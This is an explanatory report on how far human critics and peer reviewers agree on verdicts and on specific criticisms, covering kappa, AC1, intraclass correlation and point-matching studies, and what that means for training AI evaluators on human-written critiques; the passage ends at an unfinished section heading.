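# How much people disagree when they write critiques, and what that means for training AI evaluators on them

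## What critique supervision is, and how agreement is measured

An evaluator is an AI model that judges a piece of work, such as another model's answer to a question, and gives reasons for its judgement. The overall judgement, called the verdict, can be a score, an accept or reject decision, or a choice of the better of two answers. The critique is the written account of what is right or wrong with the work, and each criticism of one aspect of the work is a point. Developers use evaluators to test and train language models. In training, the evaluator's judgement becomes a reward, and the model changes in whatever way increases that reward. Researchers call an evaluator in this role a generative reward model because it generates text before giving its verdict. Older reward models output only a number.

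Critique supervision means training or testing an evaluator against human-written critiques. But two competent people who critique the same work often point out different faults. If a developer treats one person's critique as the right answer, the evaluator loses marks for every valid criticism it makes that the person left out. The harm depends on how often people disagree, and on whether they disagree about verdicts, reasons or both.

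### Why developers supervise the reasons

Most generative reward models learn from verdicts alone. They see two answers, write a critique, pick one, and earn a reward if the pick matches a human preference. Random guessing would earn that reward half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom produces the right answer. It reports that when several leading models judged paired answers, 20–30% of their correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. In one of its illustrations, an evaluator compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, calls both factually correct, and picks the right one for its better structure. The human critic had picked the same answer because the other one got the history wrong.

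Rewarding verdicts cannot fix this. *Judging the Justification* (2026) states formally that two evaluators with the same chance of reaching the right verdict can earn the same reward, no matter how different their reasons are.

Some evidence suggests that an evaluator's reasons matter when it is used to train another model. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used two evaluators with nearly equal verdict accuracy (74.1% and 74.7% on one benchmark, and within a point of each other on two more) to train separate copies of the same language model. The reward rose in both runs, but one copy kept improving on outside tests while the other's performance collapsed. On the first benchmark, the evaluator used to train the collapsed copy had unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the other evaluator. The experiment doesn't establish that the reasons caused the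 collapse, because it compared only two evaluators, which also differed in size and training. It does show that evaluators with similar verdict accuracy can lead to very different training results.

Both studies, though, count a reason as flawed when it doesn't match a reference critique. Wang and colleagues used human critiques as references, while Lai and colleagues used ones that another AI model wrote, sometimes by merging several annotators' comments. Both studies therefore treat an evaluator that names a different but real fault the same as one that makes something up, so the percentages probably overstate how often evaluators reason badly.

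Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EnGRICH* that training must supervise both the verdict and the critique. Only 12,000 of their 60,000 training examples had human critiques. An AI model extracted from those critiques the key points that a good critique should cover, and a second component learned to write key points for the remaining examples. The resulting evaluators beat the competing methods on seven benchmarks. The key points still depend on what the human critics chose to mention.

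### Peer review and paid annotation

Scientific peer review is the richest record of several experts independently critiquing the same work. A journal or conference sends each manuscript to a few specialists, who normally write their reports without seeing each other's, and some venues publish the reports. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On average, each manuscript was 8,820 words long and had 2.9 human reviews, and each review made 8.8 points.

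Annotators who judge AI answers work under quite different conditions from journal reviewers, who are usually unpaid specialists with broad instructions and no word limit. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large dataset of such annotators' judgments, which is also the source of the human critiques in *EnGRICH*. Two commercial vendors recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Where the dataset gives answer lengths, they average about 1,640 characters, or a little under 300 words. Three to five annotators commented on each answer in 50 to 250 words, and each comment had to open with a fixed sentence grading the answer from "not" to "perfectly" helpful. Only the science and coding tasks required relevant qualifications.

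These differences should affect agreement in opposite ways. Two reviewers should be less likely to find the same fault in a long manuscript than in a short answer, because the manuscript has far more places to find fault, but specialists should be more likely to agree because they share training and standards. The peer-review evidence therefore makes it reasonable to expect annotators to diverge too, but the exact rates don't apply to them.

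The HelpSteer3 data also show more agreement than there was among the annotators. For each answer, the developers kept only the three comments whose helpfulness grades agreed most, then dropped the answer if even those grades were too far apart. They reasoned that outliers tended to be mistakes. The filter used only the grades, and the developers kept three comments instead of one because people who give similar grades may point to different things to improve.

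### Agreeing on the verdict and agreeing on the reasons

Suppose someone asks an AI model how to store cooked rice, and the model answers: "Let the rice cool on the counter overnight, then seal it in a container. It will keep in the fridge for two weeks." Both pieces of advice are unsafe. One critic, Ana, writes: "Bad answer. Two weeks is far too long." A second critic, Ben, might write any of the following.

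| Ben's critique | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Bad answer. Nobody should eat rice that old." | Same as Ana's | Same as Ana's |
| "Bad answer. Rice left out overnight can make you ill." | Same as Ana's | Different |
| "Decent answer. Two weeks is too long, but most people finish their rice sooner." | Different | Same as Ana's |
| "Decent answer. It should have mentioned reheating." | Different | Different |

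A study that records only verdicts would count Ben's overnight critique as fully agreeing with Ana's. A developer who scored it against Ana's critique would count it as a miss, even though Ben is right and has arguably found the worse fault. When Ben calls the answer decent despite the two weeks, he sees the same fault as Ana but gives it less weight. They disagree about severity, meaning how much a point should count towards the verdict, and listing more faults would not settle it.

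### Statistics for verdicts and scores

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Suppose two raters check 100 points from a set of critiques and label each one valid or invalid. Both call 82 valid and 2 invalid. They disagree on the other 16, of which each rater calls eight valid. Their percent agreement is 84%.

That sounds good until one allows for luck. Each rater called 90 of the 100 points valid. Two people who said "valid" nine times in ten without reading anything would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of points. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

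kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. It occurs when one label dominates, because chance agreement is then so high that raters have little room to exceed it. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives a more extreme example, in which two raters agreed on 118 of 125 people but Scott's pi, a measure closely related to kappa, was slightly below zero.

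Gwet's remedy, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. Gwet reasoned that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they guess on only some items. Gwet estimated the share of guessed items from how evenly the labels divide, as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the raters label valid. If a guess is a coin flip, it produces agreement half the time, so the chance term is half that share, or 2p(1 − p). In the example, the chance term is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.84 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.80. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the version for more than two labels, whose chance term never exceeds 0.5.

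So the same 100 labels yield 0.11 or 0.80. Two variations on the example show where the gap comes from.

| Pair of raters | Both valid | Both invalid | Split | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 82 | 2 | 16 | 84% | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Labels evenly balanced | 42 | 42 | 16 | 84% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Both say "valid" 90% of the time, unread | 81 | 1 | 18 | 82% | 0.00 | 0.78 |

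The two statistics are equal when the labels are balanced. When the labels are lopsided, the choice between them depends on what careless raters do. AC1 is the better guide if they flip coins, but it is badly misleading if they call nearly everything valid. The pair who read nothing still score 0.78 on it. Either statistic should be reported with the raw counts. In the example, at least one rater called 18 points invalid, but both did so for only 2 of them, so the raters agree that most points are valid but hardly agree on which ones are invalid.

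Real data can show the same pattern. When Kim and colleagues had pairs of scientists judge whether reviewers' points were correct, they found 84.7% agreement, a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81. They call the AC1 "almost perfect", a label from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed for kappa. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their cut-offs were arbitrary, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the scale to AC1. The warning seems right, because two raters who read nothing can get an AC1 within a few hundredths of "almost perfect".

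For numerical scores the usual measure is the intraclass correlation. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance:

intraclass correlation = variance between works / (variance between works + unwanted variance)

From here on, "reliability" means the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the works rather than from who rated them. If differences between raters add as much variance as differences between works, reliability is 0.5.

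The intraclass correlation has two main forms, which can give quite different results. Suppose one reviewer scores three papers 3, 5 and 7, and a harsher reviewer scores them 1, 3 and 5. The consistency form ignores the constant gap between the reviewers and gives 1. The absolute-agreement form counts the gap as unwanted variance. The variance between papers is 4 and the variance between the two reviewers' averages is 2, so the result is 4 / (4 + 2), or about 0.67. The gap doesn't matter to an editor who only needs a ranking, but it does matter to one who accepts every paper scoring above 4, because the middle paper would be accepted on the first reviewer's score and rejected on the second's.

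### Measuring agreement in free text

All these statistics need labels or numbers. Two critics almost never write the same sentence, so researchers first split each critique into points and then decide which points match.

Kim and colleagues split reviews into points by hand, using the reviewers' own bullets, numbering and paragraph breaks. They compared points by target (the part of the paper at issue), criticism (what is wrong with it) and evidence. If one reviewer says that a figure lacks error bars and another says that its colours are hard to read, the target is the same but the criticism differs. Kim and colleagues counted two points as similar only if both target and criticism were the same, even if the evidence differed. Counting any shared target as a match would produce more measured agreement. Agreement also depends on how reviews are split. If one critic writes "the statistics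 are weak" and another lists three separate statistical errors, someone has to decide whether that counts as one match, three or none.

Researchers then report the matches in two ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose two reviewers make eight points each and have two in common. Coverage, the share of one reviewer's points that the other also makes, is 2 out of 8, or 25%. The other measure is the share of all possible pairs, with one point from each review, that match. There are 8 × 8 = 64 such pairs and only 2 match, which is about 3%.

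The matcher, the person or model that decides whether two points make the same criticism, is often an AI model because there are so many pairs to judge. Kim and colleagues had 65,704. On 164 pairs that they had labelled by hand, their AI matcher identified 87.1% of the true matches and correctly rejected 96.8% of the non-matches. Even with this accuracy, over half of the reported matches can be false when true matches are rare. If 30 pairs in 1,000 really match, for example, the matcher would find about 26 of them and wrongly add about 31 others. Kim and colleagues therefore applied a standard correction that uses the matcher's known error rates to estimate the true match rate. The correction adjusts the total but doesn't identify which individual matches were wrong.

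Another approach skips the yes-or-no decision and measures how far apart two texts are. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, start from the general form of a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (average distance between annotations of the same item) / (average distance between annotations of different items)

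If two people's texts about the same item are no closer than texts about unrelated items, alpha is 0. For annotations with several parts, the method can match each part of one annotation to the nearest part of the other, average those distances, and repeat in the other direction. For critiques, this would be a graded version of coverage.

Alpha's main weakness is that it depends on how distance is measured. For the same set of crowdsourced Japanese-to-English translations, Braylan and colleagues got an alpha of 0.28 by counting character edits, 0.17 with a word-overlap score designed for single sentences, and 0.45 with a measure that uses a language model to compare meanings. All three values are far below 0.667, the lowest that Krippendorff considered acceptable for simpler tasks, although Braylan and colleagues judged that the translations agreed reasonably well. They proposed instead reporting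 the share of distances between annotations of the same item that are clearly smaller than chance would produce, which was 0.90 with the meaning-based measure. They also caution that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, since annotators can all misread their instructions in the same way.

Agreement is harder to measure for critiques than for translations, because two critics of the same paper may be writing about different parts of it, while two translators of the same sentence are trying to say the same thing. Critics also borrow the paper's vocabulary, so their texts will look more similar to each other than to critiques of other papers, even when they share no criticisms. A distance measure would need to separate shared subject matter from shared criticisms before its alpha was a useful measure of agreement between critics. Matching critiques point by point is laborious, but it at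 least checks directly whether critics raise the same criticisms.

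## How far reviewers agree on the verdict

Most research on reviewer agreement concerns scores and decisions, which are easier to compare than written critiques. Studies of journals, conferences and grant agencies find fairly consistently that a single reviewer's score usually depends less on the work than on who happened to review it and how that person reacted to it.

### Journal manuscripts

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The 44 reliability or correlation coefficients had a mean of 0.34, so about a third of the variation in scores came from the manuscripts. The 26 kappa coefficients had a mean of 0.17, about a sixth of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

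The 0.34 is the reliability of one reviewer's score, not of an average over two or three reviewers. It combines 35 intraclass correlations with nine ordinary correlations between reviewers. Bornmann and colleagues took the square root of each intraclass correlation, averaged the results with the nine ordinary correlations, and squared the average. This is questionable, because the correlation between two reviewers already estimates the reliability of one of them, and squaring it makes it too small. It hardly matters here, because one of their regressions separates the two kinds of coefficient and also puts the intraclass correlations alone at about 0.34.

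If anything, 0.34 is too high. Bornmann and colleagues estimate that reliability falls from 0.40 in a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 in a study of 500. They suspect publication bias, since a small study that finds little agreement may never be published. Agreement was also higher in studies that didn't describe their rating scale, an omission they take as a sign of poorer quality. When they assumed that every study was estimating the same true reliability, which gives large studies much more weight, the mean fell to 0.23. The studies differed by far more than sampling error could explain, so that assumption is too strong, but a range of 0.23 to 0.34 seems fair.

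Discipline, decade and whether reviewers knew the authors' names made no significant difference to agreement. Agreement also didn't differ significantly between full papers and conference abstracts, which supplied 15 of the 44 coefficients, so there is no clear sign here that reviewers agree more on short texts. Abstracts are about as long as a typical AI answer, but they are an imperfect comparison because they leave out much of what a reviewer needs to know.

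### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has directly tested how likely a decision is to change with different reviewers, which reliability doesn't measure. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 170 of 1,678 submissions to two committees with separate reviewers and separate area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews. Of these, 166 completed the process. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) compare the outcome with what would happen if each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random.

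| Decision | Papers in 2014 | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accept | 22 | 10.4 |
| Only the first accepts | 21 | 31.1 |
| Only the second accepts | 22 | 31.1 |
| Both committees reject | 101 | 93.4 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%, compared with the 37.5% expected if decisions were random. People were surprised that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Overall agreement looks higher in the same data because most submissions were rejected, and the committees often agreed on those. The figure of one half is also imprecise because each committee accepted fewer than 45 papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between 38% and 64% of accepted papers would be accepted again if the review were repeated.

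The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on 882 papers, again about a tenth of submissions. This time the committees didn't know that a second copy of the paper existed. They disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, compared with the 35.1% expected from random decisions. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Submissions had increased more than fivefold since 2014, but decisions had not become noticeably more random.

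The 23% depends on what counts as disagreement. Authors withdrew 118 of the papers after seeing the first reviews, and the analysis treats these as agreements. Without them, the rate is 26.6%. Area chairs had also marked some decisions that could go either way, and counting those as agreements lowers the rate to 16.0%. Some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers who seemed friendlier, which may have made the two decisions more likely to differ.

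Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the area chairs what the other committee had written, and received comments on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of responses the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. Some disputes arose because one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

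The experiments also provide a check on the journal figures. In 2021 the two committees' average scores for a paper, before any discussion, had a correlation of 0.575. An average over several reviewers is more reliable than one review, and the Spearman-Brown formula relates the two:

reliability of an average of k reviews = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one review. Nearly every paper had at least three reviews per committee. With exactly three, a correlation of 0.575 between averages implies an r of about 0.31, and with more than three it implies a lower one. That is close to what Bornmann and colleagues found for journals.

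Cortes and Lawrence report a higher figure. They fitted a statistical model to about 6,000 review scores from 2014, correcting for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous. Half of the remaining variance was shared by a paper's reviewers, and the other half reflected individual reviewers' opinions. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores that year. But the model describes single reviews, and if those had a reliability of 0.5, averages of three should have correlated at about 0.75. Perhaps reviewers on the same committee influenced one another in discussion and came to share opinions that the other committee didn't hold. Whatever the explanation, the comparison between independent committees is the better guide to how far independent reviewers agree.

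### What predicts disagreement

If disagreement came mainly from a certain kind of reviewer or procedure, an organiser could reduce it by changing one or the other. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, looked for such causes in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. The study is a registered report, so a journal or reviewing body approved its questions and methods before the analysis began. After exclusions, 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications remained. Reviewers gave scores from 1 to 7, and these differed from the average for the same application by a mean of 0.57 points.

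The study tested 15 predictions. Four held up, seven showed no significant effect, and four showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The largest effect was that reviewers whom a funder had picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, although they were predicted to disagree less. Disagreement was about 13% higher in the humanities than in mathematics and the natural sciences, and it fell by about 12% over ten years. Reviewers with a duty to examine the application in depth disagreed about 6% less. Disagreement was about 2% lower when all the reviewers were the same gender than when they were evenly split. Neither the size of the grant nor the share of young reviewers made a significant difference.

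Even the 15% deserves some caution. Each reviewer's score is compared with an average that includes it, so the distance grows with the number of reviewers. Going from two reviewers to three raises it by about 15%, even if people disagree no more than before. The model didn't include the number of reviewers, so differences in group size could have created or hidden effects as small as these.

Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from some reviewers being consistently closer to their colleagues' scores than others. Adjusting every score for the reviewer's general harshness or generosity would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement was specific to an application, or to one reviewer's response to one application. Removing the reviewers who usually differed from their colleagues would therefore have achieved very little at these funders. A company that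 hires thousands of annotators may have more to gain, since some of them may be careless in a way that a funder's chosen specialists are not, but an annotator who disagrees with the others isn't necessarily careless.

### Weak work and strong work

Reviewers seem to agree more readily that work is weak than that it is strong. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) studied 725 biomedical grant applications. Two reviewers independently scored each one from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They called an application fundable if its average score was better than 2.0, as it was for the top 15%. Both reviewers' scores were on the unfundable side of that line for 81–82% of the weaker applications, but on the fundable side for only 33–35% of the fundable ones. The reviewers' expertise made almost no difference to either figure.

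Much of this gap comes from where the line sits. Most scores fall below it, so reviewers often agree there by chance. Suppose that reviewers are equally noisy on strong and weak applications, and that scores follow a bell curve with the mean, spread and correlation between reviewers (0.23) that Gallo and colleagues report. Agreement should then be about 75% for the weaker applications and 43% for the fundable ones. The observed gap is only slightly wider.

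Paired reviewers' raw scores differed by about one point on the weaker applications and about 0.6 points on the fundable ones. The weaker ones also occupied a wider part of the scale, however. The study therefore establishes that a short list of winners depends heavily on who draws it up, but not that people judge weak work more consistently. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 also disagreed about which papers to highlight with a talk. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers and the other picked 25, with three in common, compared with about one expected by chance.

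Reviewers' scores also seem to be less informative among good papers. Cortes and Lawrence checked how often the 2014 papers had been cited after seven years. Review scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, and a weak but real one (0.22) among the rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, citations are a rough measure of quality, and the accepted papers had all scored fairly well, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

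*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) shows how reliability can fall even when reviewers are no noisier. If the variance between works is 1 and the variance due to reviewers is 2, reliability is 1/3. If discarding the weaker works reduces the variance between works to 0.2 while the variance due to reviewers stays at 2, reliability drops to 0.2 / 2.2, or about 0.09.

Erosheva and colleagues demonstrated the effect on 2,076 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 72 that the American Institute of Biological Sciences had reviewed. Across all applications, a single review had a reliability of 0.34 in the first set and 0.37 in the second. They then ranked the applications by average score and removed the worst. When about the top 70% remained, the estimated reliability was zero in both sets. An earlier study also found zero agreement, but it used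 only 25 applications, all of which the NIH had funded. Other researchers have cited that study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

The demonstration exaggerates the effect because Erosheva and colleagues used the same scores to select the applications and to measure agreement on them. This squeezes the averages together more than selecting on true quality would. If quality follows a bell curve, keeping only the 70% of applications that are truly best would lower reliability from 0.34 to about 0.20. Keeping only the top 18%, roughly the share that the NIH funded, would lower it to about 0.10. That is still low enough to explain the earlier study's estimate of zero, which had a margin of error reaching up to 0.14.

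The same thing happens in the Norwegian data. The table gives the average distance of a score from its application's mean, the spread (standard deviation) of all scores, and the reliability of a single review.

| Funder | Average disagreement | Spread of scores | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Dam | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Research Council of Norway | 0.56 | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.66 | 1.11 | 0.29 |
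| Kavli Trust | 1.00 | 1.64 | 0.26 |

Dam's reviewers gave the most similar scores to the same application, yet their reliability was the lowest because their scores for different applications were also similar. The Kavli Trust's reviewers differed by nearly twice as much but had a higher reliability, though there were only twelve of them.

The most favourable results in the field come from the Marie Curie Actions, a European Union programme that funds research training and mobility. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) analysed 24,897 proposals, each scored out of 100 by three reviewers. For half of the proposals, the three scores differed from their mean by an average of 5.4 points or less. The intraclass correlation was 0.67, about twice the usual figure, and they concluded that agreement was high.

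Five points out of 100 could move a proposal past many of its competitors, because the final scores averaged about 80 with a standard deviation of only 11. Pina and colleagues don't state whether the 0.67 describes one reviewer or the average of three, but their other figures show that it is almost certainly the average. When two reviewers scored the same proposal on the same criterion, such as scientific quality, their scores correlated at only 0.29 to 0.37. Combining all the reported correlations between criteria, with equal weights, gives a correlation of about 0.39 between two reviewers' overall scores. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of three such reviewers has a reliability of about 0.66. A single Marie Curie reviewer was therefore only a little more reliable than one at the NIH.

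### Choosing between two good AI answers

A developer who asks annotators which of two answers is better is asking for an order, and reliability can be turned into a rate of agreement on order. If scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers will put two randomly chosen works in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is again the reliability of one review and the arcsine is in radians. With r at 0.34, they agree 61% of the time. With r at 0.10, the figure estimated above for the best 18% of applications, they agree 53% of the time, barely more than if they tossed coins. There is some direct evidence that rankings are this hard. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, researchers who had written several papers together disagreed about a third of the time on which was better, even though they knew the papers as well as anyone could.

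These percentages come from peer review, and annotators may agree more often. When they compare two answers side by side, how generously each annotator marks doesn't affect which answer they prefer, and a plain factual error in one answer may settle the choice. Measuring how much more they agree would require data on annotators. The effect of a narrow range of quality is more likely to apply to them, because it is arithmetic and holds for any group of raters. As models improve and both answers in a pair become good, agreement will drift towards 50% even if annotators are as careful as ever.

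Careful annotators often disagree when two answers are close in quality, so low agreement on such pairs is poor evidence of carelessness. To check for carelessness, a developer can mix in some pairs where one answer is much worse, since careful annotators should agree on those. Throwing out every pair that annotators disagree on is a worse remedy. It raises the agreement rate largely by removing close comparisons, which are the ones a developer most needs help with once its models are good. It also makes an evaluator look better than it is, because even a perfect evaluator would often differ from any one person's choice on close pairs.

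Averaging more reviews makes the verdict more reliable, but the number of reviewers needed rises steeply as the works get closer in quality and single reviews become less reliable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.75 takes six reviewers when a single review has a reliability of 0.34, and 27 when it has a reliability of 0.10.

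## How far reviewers agree on the reasons

Two reviewers who give a paper the same score may have different objections to it. Fiske and Fogg (1990) compared 402 reviews of 153 psychology papers and found that two reviews of the same paper typically had no critical point in common. Armstrong and Hubbard cite this result in *Does the Need for Agreement Among Reviewers Inhibit the Publication of Controversial Findings?* (1991) when they ask whether editors should require reviewers to agree. They point to research suggesting that such a rule would prevent controversial findings from being published.

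Later studies find more overlap than Fiske and Fogg did, but in all of them most of one reviewer's criticisms are missing from another's review. Their overall estimates of coverage range from 14% to 35%, probably in part because they use different methods to split reviews into points and match them.

### Points that two reviewers share

The most detailed count comes from Kim and colleagues. For each of the 82 papers they examined, they used only the first round of reports, so that every reviewer was commenting on the same version of the manuscript, and included at most three human reviewers. They then compared every point in one review with every point in the others. An AI matcher sorted the pairs into four categories based on how the scientists in the study had described overlap between reviews. The results for the 19,901 pairs of points by different human reviewers were as follows.

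| How the two points compare | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Different target | 88.3% |
| Same target, different criticism | 8.4% |
| Same target and criticism, different evidence | 3.1% |
| Same target, criticism and evidence | 0.3% |

Pairs in the last two rows count as the same criticism, and they make up 3.4% of all pairs. This share would be low even if the reviewers agreed completely. Two identical reviews of nine points each would produce 81 pairs, and only nine of those, or 11%, would match.

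Coverage is easier to interpret. On average, 25.8% of one reviewer's points had a counterpart in another reviewer's report that made the same criticism, and 43.8% had one with at least the same target. The 25.8% fits the 3.4%. Reviews in the study made 8.8 points on average, so each point had about 8.8 chances of a match. If each chance is 3.4%, the probability of at least one match is

1 − (1 − 0.034)^8.8 ≈ 0.26

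The same calculation overestimates coverage for targets. About 11.7% of pairs shared a target, which would give coverage of about 67% if shared targets were spread evenly, but the actual figure is 43.8%, probably because shared targets cluster. If two reviewers each write three points about the main experiment, those six points produce nine pairs with the same target, while the rest of their reviews may have nothing in common.

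The coverage figures also suggest that reviewers differ mostly over which parts of a paper to criticise, and less over what is wrong with those parts. Just under three-quarters of a reviewer's points did not match any criticism made by the other reviewer. About three in four of those unmatched points concerned a part of the paper that the other reviewer hadn't criticised at all. When the other reviewer had criticised the same part, they made the same criticism about 59% of the time.

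By these figures, two reviews of average length share about two points, which is still few but more than Fiske and Fogg found. Reviewers of psychology papers may have had less in common than the specialists who review for *Nature* journals, or Fiske and Fogg may have required a closer match to count two points as the same.

Pairs of points from different AI reviewers made the same criticism 20.9% of the time, about six times the human rate. Yet experts judged the AI reviewers' points correct less often than those of each paper's best human reviewer. Critics can agree because they share the same habits, so their agreement is not evidence of quality.

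### Errors by the matcher

The 3.4% depends heavily on a correction for the matcher's mistakes. Before the correction, the matcher reported that 6.0% of human pairs made the same criticism. On the 164 pairs that Kim and colleagues labelled by hand, it had found 61 of the 70 true matches (87.1%, its sensitivity) and wrongly accepted 3 of the 94 non-matches (3.2%, its false-match rate). The correction they applied is called Rogan–Gladen, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

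true rate = (reported rate − false-match rate) / (sensitivity − false-match rate)

Here that is (0.060 − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032), which comes to about 3.4% with unrounded inputs.

The correction matters so much because true matches are rare. If 200 of every 1,000 pairs really matched, the matcher would miss about 26 of them and wrongly add about 26 others, so the reported total would be almost exactly right. With only 34 true matches per 1,000 pairs, false matches far outnumber missed ones, and the reported total is nearly double the true one. Coverage is even more sensitive to false matches, because each point has about nine chances of one. Even if two reviewers never agreed on anything, their uncorrected coverage would be about 25% at this error rate.

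The false-match rate is estimated from only three mistakes in 94 non-matching pairs. The corrected rate would be 5.7% if the matcher had made one mistake, and zero if it had made six. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate therefore runs from 0.0% to 7.7%. By the same arithmetic, a rate of 7.7% would mean that reviewers shared about half their points.

Each of the 164 test pairs included at least one point by an AI reviewer, so Kim and colleagues had to assume, as they acknowledge, that the matcher's error rates are the same for pairs of human reviewers. The rates for human pairs could be higher or lower. The AI reviewers stated each criticism under a clear heading and human reviewers often don't, which could make human pairs harder to judge. But the test also had a larger share of difficult non-matches. The two points criticised the same target in different ways in 27 of its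 94 non-matching pairs, compared with fewer than one in ten of the non-matching human pairs. If the matcher makes most of its false matches on such pairs, the correction is too severe and human reviewers agree more than 3.4% of the time.

Some matches may be looser than the definition implies. After correction, 6.0% of pairs of points from the same human reviewer contained the same criticism, compared with 3.4% of pairs from different reviewers. Reviewers sometimes repeat themselves, but the splitting may also have cut single criticisms in two, or the matcher may have counted merely related points as the same. The confidence intervals overlap too much to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

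### Other estimates of coverage

The pair rate and the coverage figure come from the same matcher, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. A better check is an earlier study that used different papers and a different matcher. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) mainly compared GPT-4's feedback with human reviewers', but they also measured how far human reviewers overlapped with each other. They analysed 8,745 reviews of 3,096 papers from 15 *Nature*-family journals, and about 6,500 reviews of 1,709 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Coverage between human reviewers was 28.58% for the journals and 35.25% for ICLR.

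GPT-4 listed the criticisms in each review, then graded possible matches from 5 to 10 for similarity. Liang and colleagues kept only matches graded 7 ("strongly related") or higher, because GPT-4 graded too leniently and its lower grades didn't always agree with human judgements. They checked the matcher on 12,035 pairs of points, many of them from two human reviews. It found 87.8% of the true matches, and 77.7% of the matches it reported were correct. At those rates, it reports about 13% more matches than there really are. Correcting for this lowers coverage to roughly 25% for the journals and 31% for ICLR. The journal figure is very close to the 25.8% that Kim's team found, which makes the central estimate more believable than its wide confidence interval suggests.

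The researchers also tested whether matches come from stock complaints that would fit any paper, by pairing GPT-4's feedback on one paper with human reviews of a different paper from the same journal and broad field. Coverage fell from 30.85% to 0.43%. In the equivalent test at ICLR, where papers have more in common, it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%. These drops suggest that chance contributes little to coverage when points have to be specific. But the test used AI feedback, so it doesn't rule out that human reviewers share stock complaints with each other.

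ICLR publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so reviewer overlap can be compared by paper quality. Human reviewers covered 23.54% of each other's points on papers chosen for oral presentation, the highest honour, 24.52% on the next tier, and 43.80% on rejected papers. Liang and colleagues suggest that rejected papers have more obvious flaws, which several reviewers will notice. This may also explain why coverage is higher at ICLR than at the journals, whose published reviews are all of accepted papers. Annotators would presumably also agree more about an AI answer with a glaring error. If so, their critiques will overlap less as models improve, though none of these studies tested that.

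The lowest estimate comes from Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*. They pooled the weaknesses named by all but one of a paper's reviewers and measured what share of them the remaining review also named. The average was 27% for 50 ICLR submissions and only 14% for 31 papers in *Nature Communications*. Most of the papers in the Kim study came from that same journal, so the journal can't explain why one estimate is nearly twice the other. With 31 papers, chance may account for part of the gap. Method probably accounts for some of it too, since an AI model did the splitting and found a median of 11 separate concerns in each human review, while Kim's team, splitting by hand, found a median of seven points. (The 11 may include some praise.)

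Reviewers also seem to overlap more on serious problems than on small ones, although the evidence compares AI with people. When Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 review the same papers, its reviews covered 46% of the human concerns classed as essential, 34% of those classed as recommended changes and 12% of the minor ones. If the same pattern holds between human reviewers, two of them will both notice a paper's worst fault more often than an average coverage of about a quarter suggests.

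### Reviews of different lengths

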